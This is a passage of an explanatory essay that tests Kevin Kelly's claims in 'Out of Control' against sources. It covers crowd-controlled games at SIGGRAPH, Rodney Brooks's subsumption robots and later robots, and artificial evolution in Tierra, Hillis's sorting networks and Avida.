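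Carpenter and Carpenter noticed the same overshooting, and describe players learning to moderate the signal by having a few people show the other colour or lower their wands. Goodchild, in *subconscious consensus*, saw it too when she rebuilt the system with a camera and coloured cards. In one of her games, the height of a rocket matched the percentage of cards of one colour. The audience scored nothing in about eight games, and she was ready to give up. Then the players suddenly gained control and flew past three planets, and did about as well in the next game. They had shouted instructions in a different game that required everyone to turn their cards at the same moment, but they went quiet for the rocket. Goodchild thinks they sensed there was no point in shouting "red", since the rocket would crash if everybody obeyed.

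The formula fails when people make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average becomes:

σ√(1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)ρ)

With 2,500 people and a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error of the average is about 0.32σ, roughly the same as for ten independent people. Adding more people hardly helps, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

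Talking can create shared errors. In 2011 Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut, Frank Schweitzer and Dirk Helbing asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Swiss geography and crime, answering each question five times. Some could see other people's answers between rounds. Their estimates moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the average did not become reliably more accurate.

But influence does not always make a group's estimates worse. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in 2017 that the group's average improved when people exchanged estimates in a network where everyone had the same number of contacts, partly because the more accurate people changed their answers less. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

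### Why the plane missed the runway

For the last game, Carpenter started a flight simulator. The left half of the room controlled roll (tilting the wings) and the right half controlled pitch (raising or lowering the nose). In *Out of Control*, Kelly describes the crowd going silent as the plane approached a tiny runway, then shouting "Green, green, green!" and "More red!" The plane tilted left and was about to land wing first, so the crowd pulled up and turned round to try again. The second approach was also crooked, and they pulled up again. On the way up the plane started to roll, and the crowd took it through a full 360 degrees and gave itself a standing ovation.

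Kelly blames the failed landings on delay. In Pong, players saw the effect of their wands almost at once, but a plane takes a while to respond to its controls, so the crowd kept correcting a tilt that had already changed. A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Let *e*(*t*) be the plane's tilt at step *t*, in degrees away from level, and suppose the crowd always corrects 0.8 of the tilt it sees. If it sees the current tilt, then:

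*e*(t+1) = *e*(t) − 0.8*e*(t) = 0.2*e*(t)

If what it sees is two steps old, then:

*e*(t+1) = *e*(t) − 0.8*e*(t−2)

The table starts with a plane that has been tilted by 10 degrees for a few steps.

| Step | Tilt if the crowd sees it at once | Tilt if the crowd sees it two steps late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | −14 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −15.6 |
| 5 | 0 | −10.8 |
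| 6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 0 | 21.5 |

At step 1 the delayed crowd has almost levelled the plane, but it still sees a tilt of 10 degrees, so it pushes just as hard again. By the time it sees the plane tilting the other way, it has already pushed much too far. The next swing reaches −32 degrees, and the swings keep growing.

The remedy is to correct more gently. Replacing 0.8 with *k* and trying solutions of the form *e*(t) = λᵗ gives λ³ − λ² + *k* = 0. The tilt dies away only if every solution λ has a size below 1, and two of the solutions reach size 1 when *k* = 2 sin 18°, or about 0.62. At that value the plane rocks from side to side forever, completing a full swing every ten steps. At *k* = 0.4 it still overshoots, but from 10 degrees it swings only to −5.2 and then to 2.5. With no delay, the tilt would eventually settle for any positive *k* below 2.

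Averaging doesn't help here because everyone in the auditorium is reacting to the same out-of-date picture on the same screen. Averaging 2,500 late corrections reduces the random variation among them but not the delay they share. The shouting probably made the problem worse. When a faction yells "red" and thousands of people obey, the crowd responds more strongly to the same tilt, which amounts to raising *k*.

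Kelly's explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by changing the delay and flying again. Most of the audience had also never landed a plane, and averaging beginners' guesses does not replace a pilot's training. Carpenter and Carpenter do not mention delay when they discuss the game. They say that flying "requires very fine skills" from the whole group, and that they had been rewriting the game to make it more exciting. They also describe a puzzle in which each half of the audience turned a coloured cube around one axis, and both had to stop it with the blue side showing. A warmed-up audience could do this quickly. Both the cube and the plane required each half to get its own control right at the same time, so the division of labour cannot by itself explain the missed landings. The cube was also easier in one respect, because the crowd could overshoot a few times without causing a crash.

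Kelly finds it mysterious that the crowd turned the plane around when nobody had decided that it should. It seems less mysterious given that everyone could see the ground coming up, since thousands of people who want to avoid a crash will vote to climb without consulting one another. The roll is odder, but Kelly's claim that the same thought struck "five thousand minds" can't be quite right about the steering, because only the left half of the room controlled roll.

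### Kelly's two versions of the flight

Kelly told the story again in "Embrace the Swarm," part of his 1998 book *New Rules for the New Economy*. In this version, the 5,000 beginners "were able to land a jet" with almost no direction from above. He leaves out the two aborted landings and the roll. He also dates the show to 1990 and says every participant could steer both up and down and left and right, though in the earlier version each half of the room had only one of these controls.

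The versions also differ on the role of talking. In 1994, Kelly wrote that the crowd pulled up the second time "without lateral communication", like a flock of birds, even though he had just quoted people shouting orders at one another. In 1998, he mentioned the shouting as part of the arrangement.

*More virtual than reality* (Tinker, 1991), an online report dated 5 August 1991, settles the date. It names Carpenter's "super-multi-channel input device", meaning the audience, among the high points of that year's conference. Pete Tinker worked at a Rockwell research centre and had no evident stake in Kelly's argument. He confirms the wands, "Consensus Pong" and the flight simulator, and doubts that many of those present had ever had so much fun at a conference. He does not mention how the flight ended.

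*Squidball* (Bregler, Castiglia and colleagues, 2005) also describes the flight simulator and calls it surprising how quickly audiences learned to control Carpenter's games, but it reports no landing either. Sally Rosenthal, a co-author, appears to be the person who chaired the Electronic Theater in 1991. Carpenter and Carpenter also don't claim a successful landing, though they had good reason to mention one.

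The 1994 version is more believable. Kelly wrote it closer to the event and in much more detail, and it describes a failure that was awkward for his argument. By 1998 he was using the flight as evidence of the power of "dumb control", and a crowd that lands the plane makes a better example than one that misses the runway twice. He may simply have misremembered. Either way, the landing should not count as evidence of what a crowd can do.

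Kelly retold the story because of its sequel, in which the audience had to steer a submarine through an underwater world and collect a sea monster's eggs. They could move it up, down, forwards and back, and open and close its claws. At first the submarine did not move because people's instructions cancelled out. Then Carpenter called over the loudspeaker, "Why don't you guys go to the right?" The submarine shot off to the right, and the audience managed the rest by itself.

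Kelly places this about five years after the first show, but SIGGRAPH's *Visual Proceedings* (1994) lists the game three years after it, as The Loch Ness Expedition. In its description, the audience splits into several teams to run the submarine and save the monster's eggs. The programme was published before the show, so it can confirm the game but not the deadlock, for which Kelly is the only witness.

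A deadlock is at least what one would expect mathematically. If 5,000 people each choose left or right by tossing a coin, the typical surplus on one side is √5,000, or about 71 people. That is 1.4 per cent of the crowd, so the submarine would get only 1.4 per cent of a full push. The averaging that steadied the paddle in Pong would hold the submarine almost still, and a larger crowd would move it even less. Reynolds's simulated birds had the same trouble when he averaged their conflicting requests. Bees break such ties with stop signals, but Carpenter's software had no equivalent, so he had to break the tie himself.

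Kelly calls Carpenter's remark "the voice of leadership" and credits him with giving the crowd a vision of where to aim. This somewhat overstates the importance of a suggestion to turn right. Kelly does not say that Carpenter knew where the eggs were, and "left" might have worked just as well. The suggestion worked because everyone heard it at the same time. Kelly nevertheless concluded that a swarm needs a little direction from the top, an idea he later developed at length.

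### What Carpenter controlled

In a BBC documentary that Goodchild quotes, Carpenter recalls that he wanted to see what would happen at the 1991 show "if no hierarchy existed at all". He says that the players formed "a kind of a subconscious consensus". Nobody told individuals when to turn their wands, but the audience depended on Carpenter for almost everything else.

Carpenter chose the games, the speed of the ball, the number the crowd had to draw, and which half of the room controlled what. His software counted every wand equally and turned the totals into movement, but he could have written it to ignore half the wands. His screen gave everyone the same view of the result. Kelly acknowledges that this view made the audience different from a flock, since a bird has no overall picture of its flock, whereas people in the auditorium watched themselves form a 5.

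By Kelly's definition, the members of a swarm influence one another as peers, but in the auditorium most of the influence passed through one computer. People could shout to their neighbours, but they steered by sending a signal to the computer and watching the result on the screen. Nobody would notice if a single wand failed, just as a swarm can lose a member and carry on. But a swarm can also survive without a centre, whereas the game would have ended if the computer had failed.

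This arrangement also gives power to whoever runs it. Carpenter and Carpenter report that some people worried someone might use the system to control an excited crowd. The Carpenters thought this unlikely because the experience depended on personal choice. They added, however, that they owned the patent in the United States, Europe, Japan and several other countries, and intended people to use the system for fun and cooperation.

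### Later crowds at the controls

A crowd does better when it has time to think. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to vote on the opposing moves. More than 50,000 people took part. The game lasted 62 moves and about four months. With roughly two days a move, delay was no problem, and players could argue about each position on a message board before voting. Several young experts recommended moves, and for most of the game the voters followed one of them, Irina Krush. Kasparov won, but he had to work very hard. The crowd played impressively, but the game is less impressive as an example of a leaderless crowd, because Krush and the people analysing with her did so much to guide it. The vote also picked one complete move each time, since different chess moves can't be averaged.

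Twitch Plays Pokémon, in 2014, was nearly the opposite. Viewers of a live video stream typed commands such as "up" or "A" to control one character in a children's adventure game, and at first the software carried out the commands one after another without averaging them. The video reached viewers tens of seconds late, so they were always responding to an old position. The character wandered in circles and repeatedly fell off ledges. The programmer then added a mode in which viewers voted for the next command, and let them vote on which mode to use. More than a million people typed commands, and they finished the game after 16 days. Unlike someone landing a plane, a player who loses a battle in this game can go back and try again, so the crowd could make thousands of mistakes and still finish.

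Bregler and colleagues went back to SIGGRAPH in 2004 with a game for audiences of up to 4,000. The crowd batted around giant weather balloons, which 22 cameras tracked and a computer used as joysticks. Instead of everybody having a vote, only the people near a balloon could control it at any moment. The game's creators considered it a great success as entertainment. It took five operators to run, including one to watch the audience and a show controller to coordinate the team.

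*Twitch* and Carpenter's games gave every participant the same weight, which is fair but wasteful if some people play much better than others. *Crowdsourcing Controller* (2022) describes an online game in which several players control one character. The software collects their commands over a short period, estimates how reliable each player is, and holds a vote weighted towards the reliable ones. This led to higher scores. Adjusting the length of the voting period to the incoming commands also worked better than keeping it fixed. Both improvements came from the central software, and the players' task stayed the same.

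## Insect-like robots without a central controller

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent the late 1980s building robots without a central controller, unlike Carpenter's auditorium, where every signal passed through one computer. Brooks's robots gave Kelly his model of how people should control machines. According to MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks* (2019), Brooks had the idea for these robots in December 1984, when he was hot, bored and isolated at his in-laws' home in Thailand.

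In *Out of Control*, Kelly contrasts Brooks's approach with Ambler, a six-legged robot that Carnegie Mellon University built for exploring planets. Ambler was 19 feet tall and weighed two tons, and its computer was so heavy that it stayed on the ground. The robot updated an internal map of its surroundings after every step. In December 1990, after a decade of work, it walked about 100 feet across a courtyard. Kelly remarks that an ant could cross the courtyard twice in the time that walk took, without a map.

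### The paper and the book's title

In *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control* (1989), Brooks and his MIT colleague Anita Flynn proposed exploring the solar system with many small robots instead of one large one. They argued that mass-produced rovers of one or two kilograms would be cheap to launch, and that a mission could lose several and still succeed. They thought it would be possible "within a few years" to invade a planet with millions of tiny robots.

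Science magazine used the title as a headline for Waldrop (1990), *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control*, a report on the MIT laboratory. Errol Morris borrowed it for a documentary in which Brooks appears, as *Fast, Cheap & Two Thumbs Up* explains. Brooks also thinks that NASA's motto "faster, cheaper, better" was a cleaned-up version of the title.

Kelly cites the paper by name and says the phrase was a slogan that engineers wore on buttons before Brooks used it. His own title therefore probably echoes it, though "out of control" is too common an expression for the match to prove much. Kelly (2009) wrote in *Remix of Out of Control* that he had never been happy with the title, but he did not say where it came from.

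Brooks and Flynn also used "out of control" differently from Kelly. They meant that operators on Earth, whose signals take minutes to arrive, would not control the robots. Kelly mainly means that nothing inside the system is in charge. A rover with one central computer could fit Brooks and Flynn's meaning but not Kelly's.

### Behaviours in layers

A conventional robot of the 1980s combined its sensor readings into a model of the world, used the model to plan, and then moved. Brooks left out both the model and the plan. He called his alternative the subsumption architecture, because higher layers of behaviour can subsume, or take over, the work of lower ones. A builder proceeds like this:

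1. Link a sensor to a motor so that the robot does one simple thing, such as stopping when something is right in front of it.
2. Test this behaviour on a real robot until it works.
3. Add a second behaviour that runs at the same time and has its own links to the sensors.
4. Where the two conflict, let the new one override the old. It can *inhibit* the old behaviour by blocking its messages, or *suppress* it by putting its own messages in their place.
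5. Leave the old behaviour as it is, so that it takes over again whenever the new one stops sending messages.

Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers. The lowest treated each sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle and moved the robot in the direction of the combined pushes. The second layer added a random heading every ten seconds or so, and the third steered towards distant places. This method of avoiding obstacles can fail when the pushes cancel out, as Reynolds found with his simulated birds, but Allen also had a separate reflex that stopped it when something was directly ahead.

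The layers communicate almost entirely through their effects on the world. Brooks and Flynn describe Herbert, a robot that took empty soda cans from people's desks. One behaviour drove it up to a can. The arm reached out once the robot was stationary, and the hand closed when anything broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the arm would carry on as if it had found the can itself. Brooks and Flynn saw no need for an internal map because "the world really is a rather good model of itself".

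### Genghis, from standing to following

The robot that most impressed Kelly was Genghis, which had six legs, weighed about a kilogram and took twelve weeks to build. *A Robot that Walks* (Brooks, 1989) describes its network of 57 small controllers. Each is an "augmented finite state machine", a simple device that is always in one of a few states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The numbers for each layer below follow from the paper's description.

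| Layer | Controllers added | Total | What the robot can now do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 12 | 12 | Hold its legs in position |
| Simple walking | 20 | 32 | Walk without sensing the ground |
| Force balancing | 12 | 44 | Ease off a leg that meets too much resistance |
| Leg lifting | 6 | 50 | Step higher after a leg hits something |
| Whiskers | 2 | 52 | Raise a front leg before it hits something |
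| Pitch stabilisation | 2 | 54 | Keep loaded legs from giving way on a slope |
| Prowling | 2 | 56 | Stand still until something moves nearby |
| Steered prowling | 1 | 57 | Turn towards the movement and follow it |

Each leg has one motor that swings it forward and backward and another that raises and lowers it. Two reflexes produce much of the walking motion. One swings a raised leg forward and the other lowers it. A single balancing controller adds up the swing angles of all six legs, counting forward as positive and backward as negative, and adjusts the legs to bring the sum back to zero.

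Suppose all six legs start at zero and one of them rises and swings forward 25 degrees. The leg angles now add up to 25, so the balancing controller moves the other five legs back until each is at −5. Their feet are on the ground, so this pushes the body forward. The raised leg then comes down, and another can go up.

One more controller sets when each leg lifts. Brooks made two versions. One lifts a different leg every 0.4 seconds, and the other lifts three legs together every 1.2 seconds, so both complete a cycle in 2.4 seconds. He could change the robot's gait by swapping only this controller.

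To measure the effect of some of the later layers, Brooks had Genghis walk over a single obstacle five centimetres high and recorded how much its body pitched forwards and backwards. The standard deviation of the readings fell from 3.59 to 2.33 with force balancing, and to 1.92 with pitch stabilisation, a total reduction of 47 per cent. He does not report how many times he repeated the test.

The top two layers made Genghis follow people. When infrared sensors detected a moving person, the prowling layer stopped blocking the signals that lift the legs. The steering controller turned the robot by shortening the backward swing of the legs on the person's side. The leg controllers received no information about the person, so following people is emergent in Kelly's sense.

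Kelly nevertheless exaggerates when he says that Genghis had no brain and that no one place governed its walking. Brooks and Flynn count five of the robot's 57 controllers as central, and walking depends on two of them. Without the one that times the steps, Genghis stands still. Kelly also says that each leg had its own microprocessor, but the robot had four for its six legs. He says that if one leg failed, the other five would find a new gait as easily as a cockroach does. Brooks's paper reports no such test, and the robot's timing controller sends signals in a fixed pattern whatever the legs are doing.

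Genghis also did not organise itself. Brooks designed every controller and decided in advance which ones could override others, so the robot is better evidence that a design can be distributed than that a designer is unnecessary. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of Brooks's ideas, quotes his warning that useful behaviour is not guaranteed to emerge from small units, though careful design often produces it.

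### Kelly's nation of towns

In *Out of Control*, Kelly turns the method into a general recipe: do simple things first, learn to do them flawlessly, add new layers without changing the old ones, and repeat. He later calls this law "Grow by chunking". He says the recipe applies to "most creations" and is a way to manage any type of complexity.

Kelly's main example is a nation. The builder starts with towns and gets their streets, plumbing and law working, then adds counties to run courts and schools for a whole district, then states, and finally a federal government. Each layer takes over some of the work of those below. Kelly says that if the federal government disappeared, the towns would still look after their streets and plumbing. He contrasts this with having to call a Federal Sewer Pipe Repair Department in Washington about the pipe outside your house.

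The sewer example supports local control of sewers, but a nation lacks much of what made the method work on Genghis. Brooks could decide which of the robot's layers had priority, whereas citizens have a stake in which level of government has priority and disagree about it. Americans fought a civil war partly over that question. An override on Genghis lasted two ticks of a 0.04-second clock unless the higher layer kept renewing it, while a federal law stays in force until someone repeals it. It is also easy to see whether a robot has climbed over an obstacle, but people disagree about what it would mean for a school to work flawlessly.

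The history doesn't fit well either, since American towns and counties get their legal powers from the states. Kelly also likens Brooks's scheme to a market economy, where people respond to prices without central instructions. But sellers in a market have no higher layer that can override their decisions, so subsumption can't be an exact model of both a market and a federal government.

Kelly then claims that institutions, factories, economies and robots "will all fail to thrive if designed around a central command". His evidence is the collapse of the Soviet Union and the poor record of robots like Ambler. Later robots have not supported his claim.

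### One rover on Mars and 1,024 robots on a table

Kelly expected a flock of small rovers to be the centrepiece of a Mars mission in 1997, but only one, Sojourner, landed that July. In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, Brooks recalls that he had helped start the project that produced Sojourner, and that tests of his company's small rovers forced NASA to add it to the mission. NASA's next rovers were larger. Curiosity and Perseverance, which landed in 2012 and 2021, weigh about 900 and 1,000 kilograms, and teams on Earth plan their work.

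As with any swarm, spare rovers protect a mission only if they fail independently. Kelly expected cold and heat to destroy most of the robots' chips within months, and these temperatures would affect all the robots at once.

In the best-known test of a large robot swarm, held indoors at Harvard in 2014, Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal got 1,024 robots called Kilobots to arrange themselves into shapes such as a star and the letter K. A Kilobot is about three centimetres wide, shuffles on vibrating legs, and exchanges infrared signals only with robots a few body widths away.

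The researchers gave every robot the same program and a picture of the shape, and placed four robots to mark where the shape should begin. Robots on the outside of the crowd then moved along its edge. Each one calculated its position from its distances to neighbours that already had positions. Once inside the shape, it stopped when it was about to leave again or came up against a robot that had already settled. Forming a shape took about twelve hours.

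A thousand simple robots carried out a plan without a leader and coped with jams and slow members, so the experiment was a real success for bottom-up control. But they relied on the experimenters to choose the shape and give every Kilobot a complete picture of it. Each robot then estimated its own place in the shape, so it had just the kind of internal model that Brooks had left out.

### Vacuum cleaners that learned to make maps

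Brooks's approach did much better in the home. Kelly reported in 1994 that Brooks envisioned a small robot that would stay under the sofa and vacuum at random when nobody was home. iRobot, a company Brooks founded with Colin Angle and Helen Greiner, launched the Roomba in 2002. Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the company had put 55 million cleaning robots into homes by July 2026.

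Early Roombas were close to what Kelly described. They bounced off furniture, followed walls and eventually covered most of the floor. From 2015, however, iRobot sold models that made maps. A robot that reacts only to its current sensor readings can't tell which rooms it has already cleaned.

Brooks had helped invent the mapping method himself. In March 1985, the year he wrote his first paper on subsumption, he published another on how a robot can correct its map when it revisits a place. This became the basis of simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks explains that SLAM took about thirty years to become practical and now makes his current company possible. His rejection of maps thus looks partly like a response to the hardware of the time, since Genghis had only about a kilobyte of working memory. In a 2025 talk, *Getting Robots Deployed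 at Scale*, Brooks credited today's "golden age" of robot deployment to powerful onboard computers, deep learning and mature mapping, among other things.

Layers and priorities have lasted better. Brooks wrote in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I* (2018) that other researchers had developed his approach into behaviour trees, which were by then used in drones, factory robots and two thirds of the world's video games. A behaviour tree is a program that checks possible actions in a set order and runs one whose conditions hold. It keeps the small, reusable behaviours, but every check starts from a single root, so it is more centralised than Genghis was.

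### Humanoids and what Brooks says now

Many of the leading robots of 2025 and 2026 are humanoids that rely on neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The American company Figure announced one such system, Helix, in February 2025. Its larger network interprets images and instructions seven to nine times a second, and a smaller one uses the result to control the robot's upper body 200 times a second.

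Figure's design keeps fast control beneath slow control but drops the rule against changing the lower layer. Figure trained the two networks together, so an error in movement could alter both. The fast network also needs the slow one's output, whereas Genghis could walk with its upper layers switched off. The builder of such a robot can no longer perfect one behaviour and then leave it alone, as Kelly's recipe centrally required.

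Most humanoids still learn from human operators or in simulators, according to Scientific American. Figure and Tesla now also use video of people doing chores, and Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras. Brooks thinks this will fail. He calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Fortune, 2026).

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks's main objection is that video does not record touch or force, which human hands depend on. He accepts learning as a method and grants that it transformed speech recognition, but says it did so because engineers first processed the sound in ways that preserved what a listener needs. He also quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who finds that robots can learn to fold towels and T-shirts from demonstrations. Holson thinks this works because folding needs little force and only has to be precise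 to within one to three centimetres.

Forecasts for humanoid robots differ widely. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called them "a few-years-away problem". That September, Brooks predicted that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia makes chips for robots and Brooks's company, Robust AI, makes warehouse robots on wheels. A robot that learned delicate handwork from video alone would refute Brooks's argument about touch. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he argues more broadly that the technologies that reshaped the economy each took more than fifty years of large-scale use to do so.

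Brooks's warehouse robots are still "out of control" in the 1989 paper's sense, because they have no remote operators. He adds that anyone working near one can grab it by the handlebar and send it somewhere else.

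## Software that evolves: Tierra and sorting networks

Brooks designed every layer of his walking robot by hand. Kelly expected engineers to design fewer machines this way and breed more of them. In artificial evolution, a computer makes many slightly different copies of a program, keeps the ones that do best, and copies those in turn. Kelly argues in *Out of Control* that natural selection is inevitable once three conditions hold: the members of a population vary, the variation affects how many offspring they leave, and the offspring inherit it. None of these conditions requires a living body, so programs in a computer can meet them too.

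In his summary of *Out of Control*, Kelly says artificial evolution will be the most potent force in technology. He told James that the book's subtitle was once *The Rise of Artificial Evolution*. In chapter 15, he claims that people have already built machines as complicated as unassisted engineering allows. He predicts that two hundred years from now, artificial adaptation will be "the central organizing force in our society", as electricity is today.

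Like swarms, evolved designs can be useful without being understandable. Kelly's best example in *Out of Control* is a formula bred by John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, to sort about 200 points by which of two intertwined spirals they lay on. Koza started with 10,000 random formulas and had the computer swap parts between the better ones. The winner classified every point correctly, but it was a long tangle of nested sines and divisions that Kelly calls incomprehensible. Koza eventually worked out how it operated, though, by tracing its ancestors. Kelly also admits that almost any high-school algebra student could describe the spirals in one line, and that Koza's set-up had not rewarded short answers.

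### How Tierra worked

Thomas Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes a more ambitious experiment. Ray was a tropical ecologist, and he wanted to create life in a computer, not just simulate it. He counted a system as living if it copied itself and was capable of open-ended evolution, so that it could go on producing structures that its creator had not designed. His system, Tierra, works like this:

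1. A simulated computer has a memory, the "soup", with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray put a single program into it, the "ancestor", whose 80 instructions do nothing except copy themselves.
2. Every program has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns.
3. A program measures its own length, reserves a free block of memory of that size, and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then runs as a separate program.
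4. The system flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. It also flips bits at random anywhere in the soup, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed.
5. When the soup is about 80 per cent full, a "reaper" starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom and move up when they make errors, so the reaper mostly removes old and faulty ones.

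Random changes break almost any ordinary program, so Ray invented a language with only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. To jump to another piece of code, a program gives a short pattern of 0s and 1s, and its processor searches for the nearest matching pattern. Ray took the idea from protein molecules, which find each other by shape rather than by location.

### Parasites and shrinking programs

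This way of searching soon produced parasites. In the ancestor, the pattern marking the start of the copying routine differs by one bit from the pattern marking the end of the program. If a mutation flips that bit, the program measures its length only up to the start of the routine, as 45 instructions instead of 80. Its offspring then contains only the first 45 instructions and has no copying routine. When the offspring searches for one, its processor finds and runs a neighbour's. Tierra stops programs from overwriting each other but lets them read and run each other's code.

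Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. If they became too common, many couldn't find a host nearby, made errors and died. The two populations then rose and fell in cycles, like predators and prey. Longer runs produced defences and further kinds of exploitation. The table gives typical program lengths from Ray's paper, plus the length of the shortest independent program, which appeared in later runs.

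| Length in instructions | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 80 | The ancestor, which copies itself |
| 45 | A parasite that runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| 79 | A host that resists the 45s |
| 51 | A parasite that can live off the 79s |
| 80 | A "hyper-parasite", which takes over the processor of any parasite that runs its code |
| 61 | A "social" program, which can copy itself only next to similar programs |
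| 27 | A "cheater", which sits between social programs and takes over their processors |
| 22 | The shortest program that copies itself without help |

Short programs had an advantage because they took less time to copy. Ray tells Kelly in *Out of Control* that he had hoped evolution might shorten the ancestor to about 75 instructions. He left Tierra running overnight and found a program of 22 instructions the next morning. A student at MIT who tried to write an equivalent by hand got no lower than 31. *Evolving Parallel Computation*, a later paper on Tierra, also gives 22 as the minimum.

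Kelly concludes, "What humans can't engineer, evolution can," but the evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. Ray had written the ancestor to debug the simulator, and he calls it "not a particularly clever one". It contained 48 instructions that served only as markers, so there was plenty to cut. It is remarkable that random changes beat a student at all, but one student's attempt doesn't show what engineers cannot do.

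Kelly also describes what happened when Ray changed Tierra to give programs computer time in proportion to their length, so that short ones would lose their advantage. Eventually a 36-instruction program appeared that measured its length correctly and then doubled the answer. Tierra treated it as 72 instructions long and gave it twice the time it should have had. In one of the runs in Ray's paper, programs measured only from their start to their middle, so the same doubling gave the right length.

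Parasites also kept Tierra more varied. Ray switched off mutation and put hosts of 20 different lengths into the soup. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest kinds remained. When he repeated this with one kind of parasite added, 16 kinds, including the parasite, remained after 35 million instructions. He appears to have made this comparison only once, but Hillis independently found that parasites could stop a population from converging too early.

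### What a sorting network does

Danny Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, a computer with 65,536 processors, wanted to evolve a short sorting network, which is a sequence of comparators. Each comparator compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if the larger one comes first. The sequence of comparisons is the same whatever the numbers are, which makes these networks useful in switching circuits.

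Five comparators are enough to sort four numbers. With the input 4, 2, 3, 1, every one of them makes a swap:

| Comparator | Positions compared | Numbers found there | Sequence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second | 4 and 2 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | Third and fourth | 3 and 1 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |
| 3 | First and third | 2 and 1 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
| 4 | Second and fourth | 4 and 3 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
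| 5 | Second and third | 3 and 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

No network can sort four numbers with only four comparators. Four numbers can arrive in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and each order needs a different combination of swaps. Since each comparator either swaps or doesn't, four comparators allow only 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

For 16 numbers, the same reasoning shows only that a network needs at least 45 comparators. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, describes how people found successively smaller networks. A 1962 design used 65 comparators, which its inventors thought was the best possible. Others reached 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969. Later in 1969, M. W. Green reached 60, which was still the record when Hillis wrote.

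These networks are fairly easy to test because one that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will sort anything. For a network with 16 inputs, 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests can replace the roughly 21 trillion needed to try every order of 16 different numbers.

### Tests that evolve

Hillis filled his computer with 65,536 networks arranged on a grid. In each generation, the computer scored them by the share of test cases they sorted correctly and discarded the worse half. It then spliced together neighbouring survivors and made occasional random changes. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network that sorted every input correctly had 65 comparators, no better than the 1962 design.

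Hillis found that a few reasonably good solutions would take over the grid, and the networks could not improve without first getting worse. He also found that most of the tests had become too easy to separate good networks from slightly flawed ones. For example, a network that sorts 99 per cent of cases correctly has a 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 86 per cent chance of passing 15 random tests.

He therefore let the tests evolve as well. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test cases that shared a spot on the grid with a network, and its score was the number of cases the network got wrong. When many networks had the same flaw, test cases that exposed it multiplied, which gave networks without the flaw an advantage. The population no longer got stuck, even after tens of thousands of generations, and each generation needed fewer tests. The best network had 61 comparators, fewer than any human design except Green's.

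Kelly tells this story in *Out of Control* and correctly says that the result was one step short of the human record. He also says that each program began as a random sequence of instructions, but Hillis gave all the networks the same first 32 comparators, because most of the best human designs started that way. Evolution therefore had to find only about 29 of the 61. The experiment built on so much human engineering that it doesn't support a sharp contrast between engineering and evolution. Evolution did better on a smaller problem in 1995, when Hugues Juillé's evolutionary search found a network for 13 numbers with 45 comparators, one fewer than the best human design.

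### When the novelty ran out

Ray's longest runs had already suggested a limit to the creativity of Tierra's programs, though Kelly writes in *Out of Control* that "there is no end" to it. When program length gave no advantage, populations stayed near the ancestor's length for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, then jumped to lengths of about 400 to 800 within one or two million instructions. After that, the leading programs kept changing, but Ray had not seen a population settle in a different range of lengths.

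In two populations, the programs grew longer still, to between 700 and 1,400 instructions, and the populations died out. Ray suspected that their mutation rate was too high for such long programs. If each instruction has a one-in-1,000 chance of being copied wrongly, a program of 80 instructions copies itself perfectly about 92 per cent of the time (0.999⁸⁰), but one of 1,400 does so only about 25 per cent of the time. A run that favoured long programs produced some with more than 23,000 instructions, though longer programs do not necessarily have new abilities.

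Ray had hoped that programs would keep adapting to one another and so become ever more diverse. During the 1990s he extended Tierra to a network of many computers, aiming for something like the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared, but this never happened. Hillis's system had even less room for novelty, since it could produce only sorting networks.

Kelly anticipated the problem in *Out of Control*, where he writes that natural selection alone is "not enough, not by miles". He says open-ended artificial evolution would probably also need separate lineages that can merge, mutations partly directed by information from the environment, whole groups of functions that can change at once, and development that favours certain standard forms.

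### Rewards and loopholes

Avida, which researchers at the California Institute of Technology started in 1993, resembles Tierra but also gives programs extra computer time for useful calculations. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used it to study how complex abilities evolve. The hardest of their nine tasks was to compare two numbers bit by bit and mark where they matched. This ability evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler calculations also earned computer time, but in none of 50 when only the hardest task did. This is good evidence for Kelly's law about growing complex systems out of simpler ones that work, although the experimenters had chosen which steps to reward.

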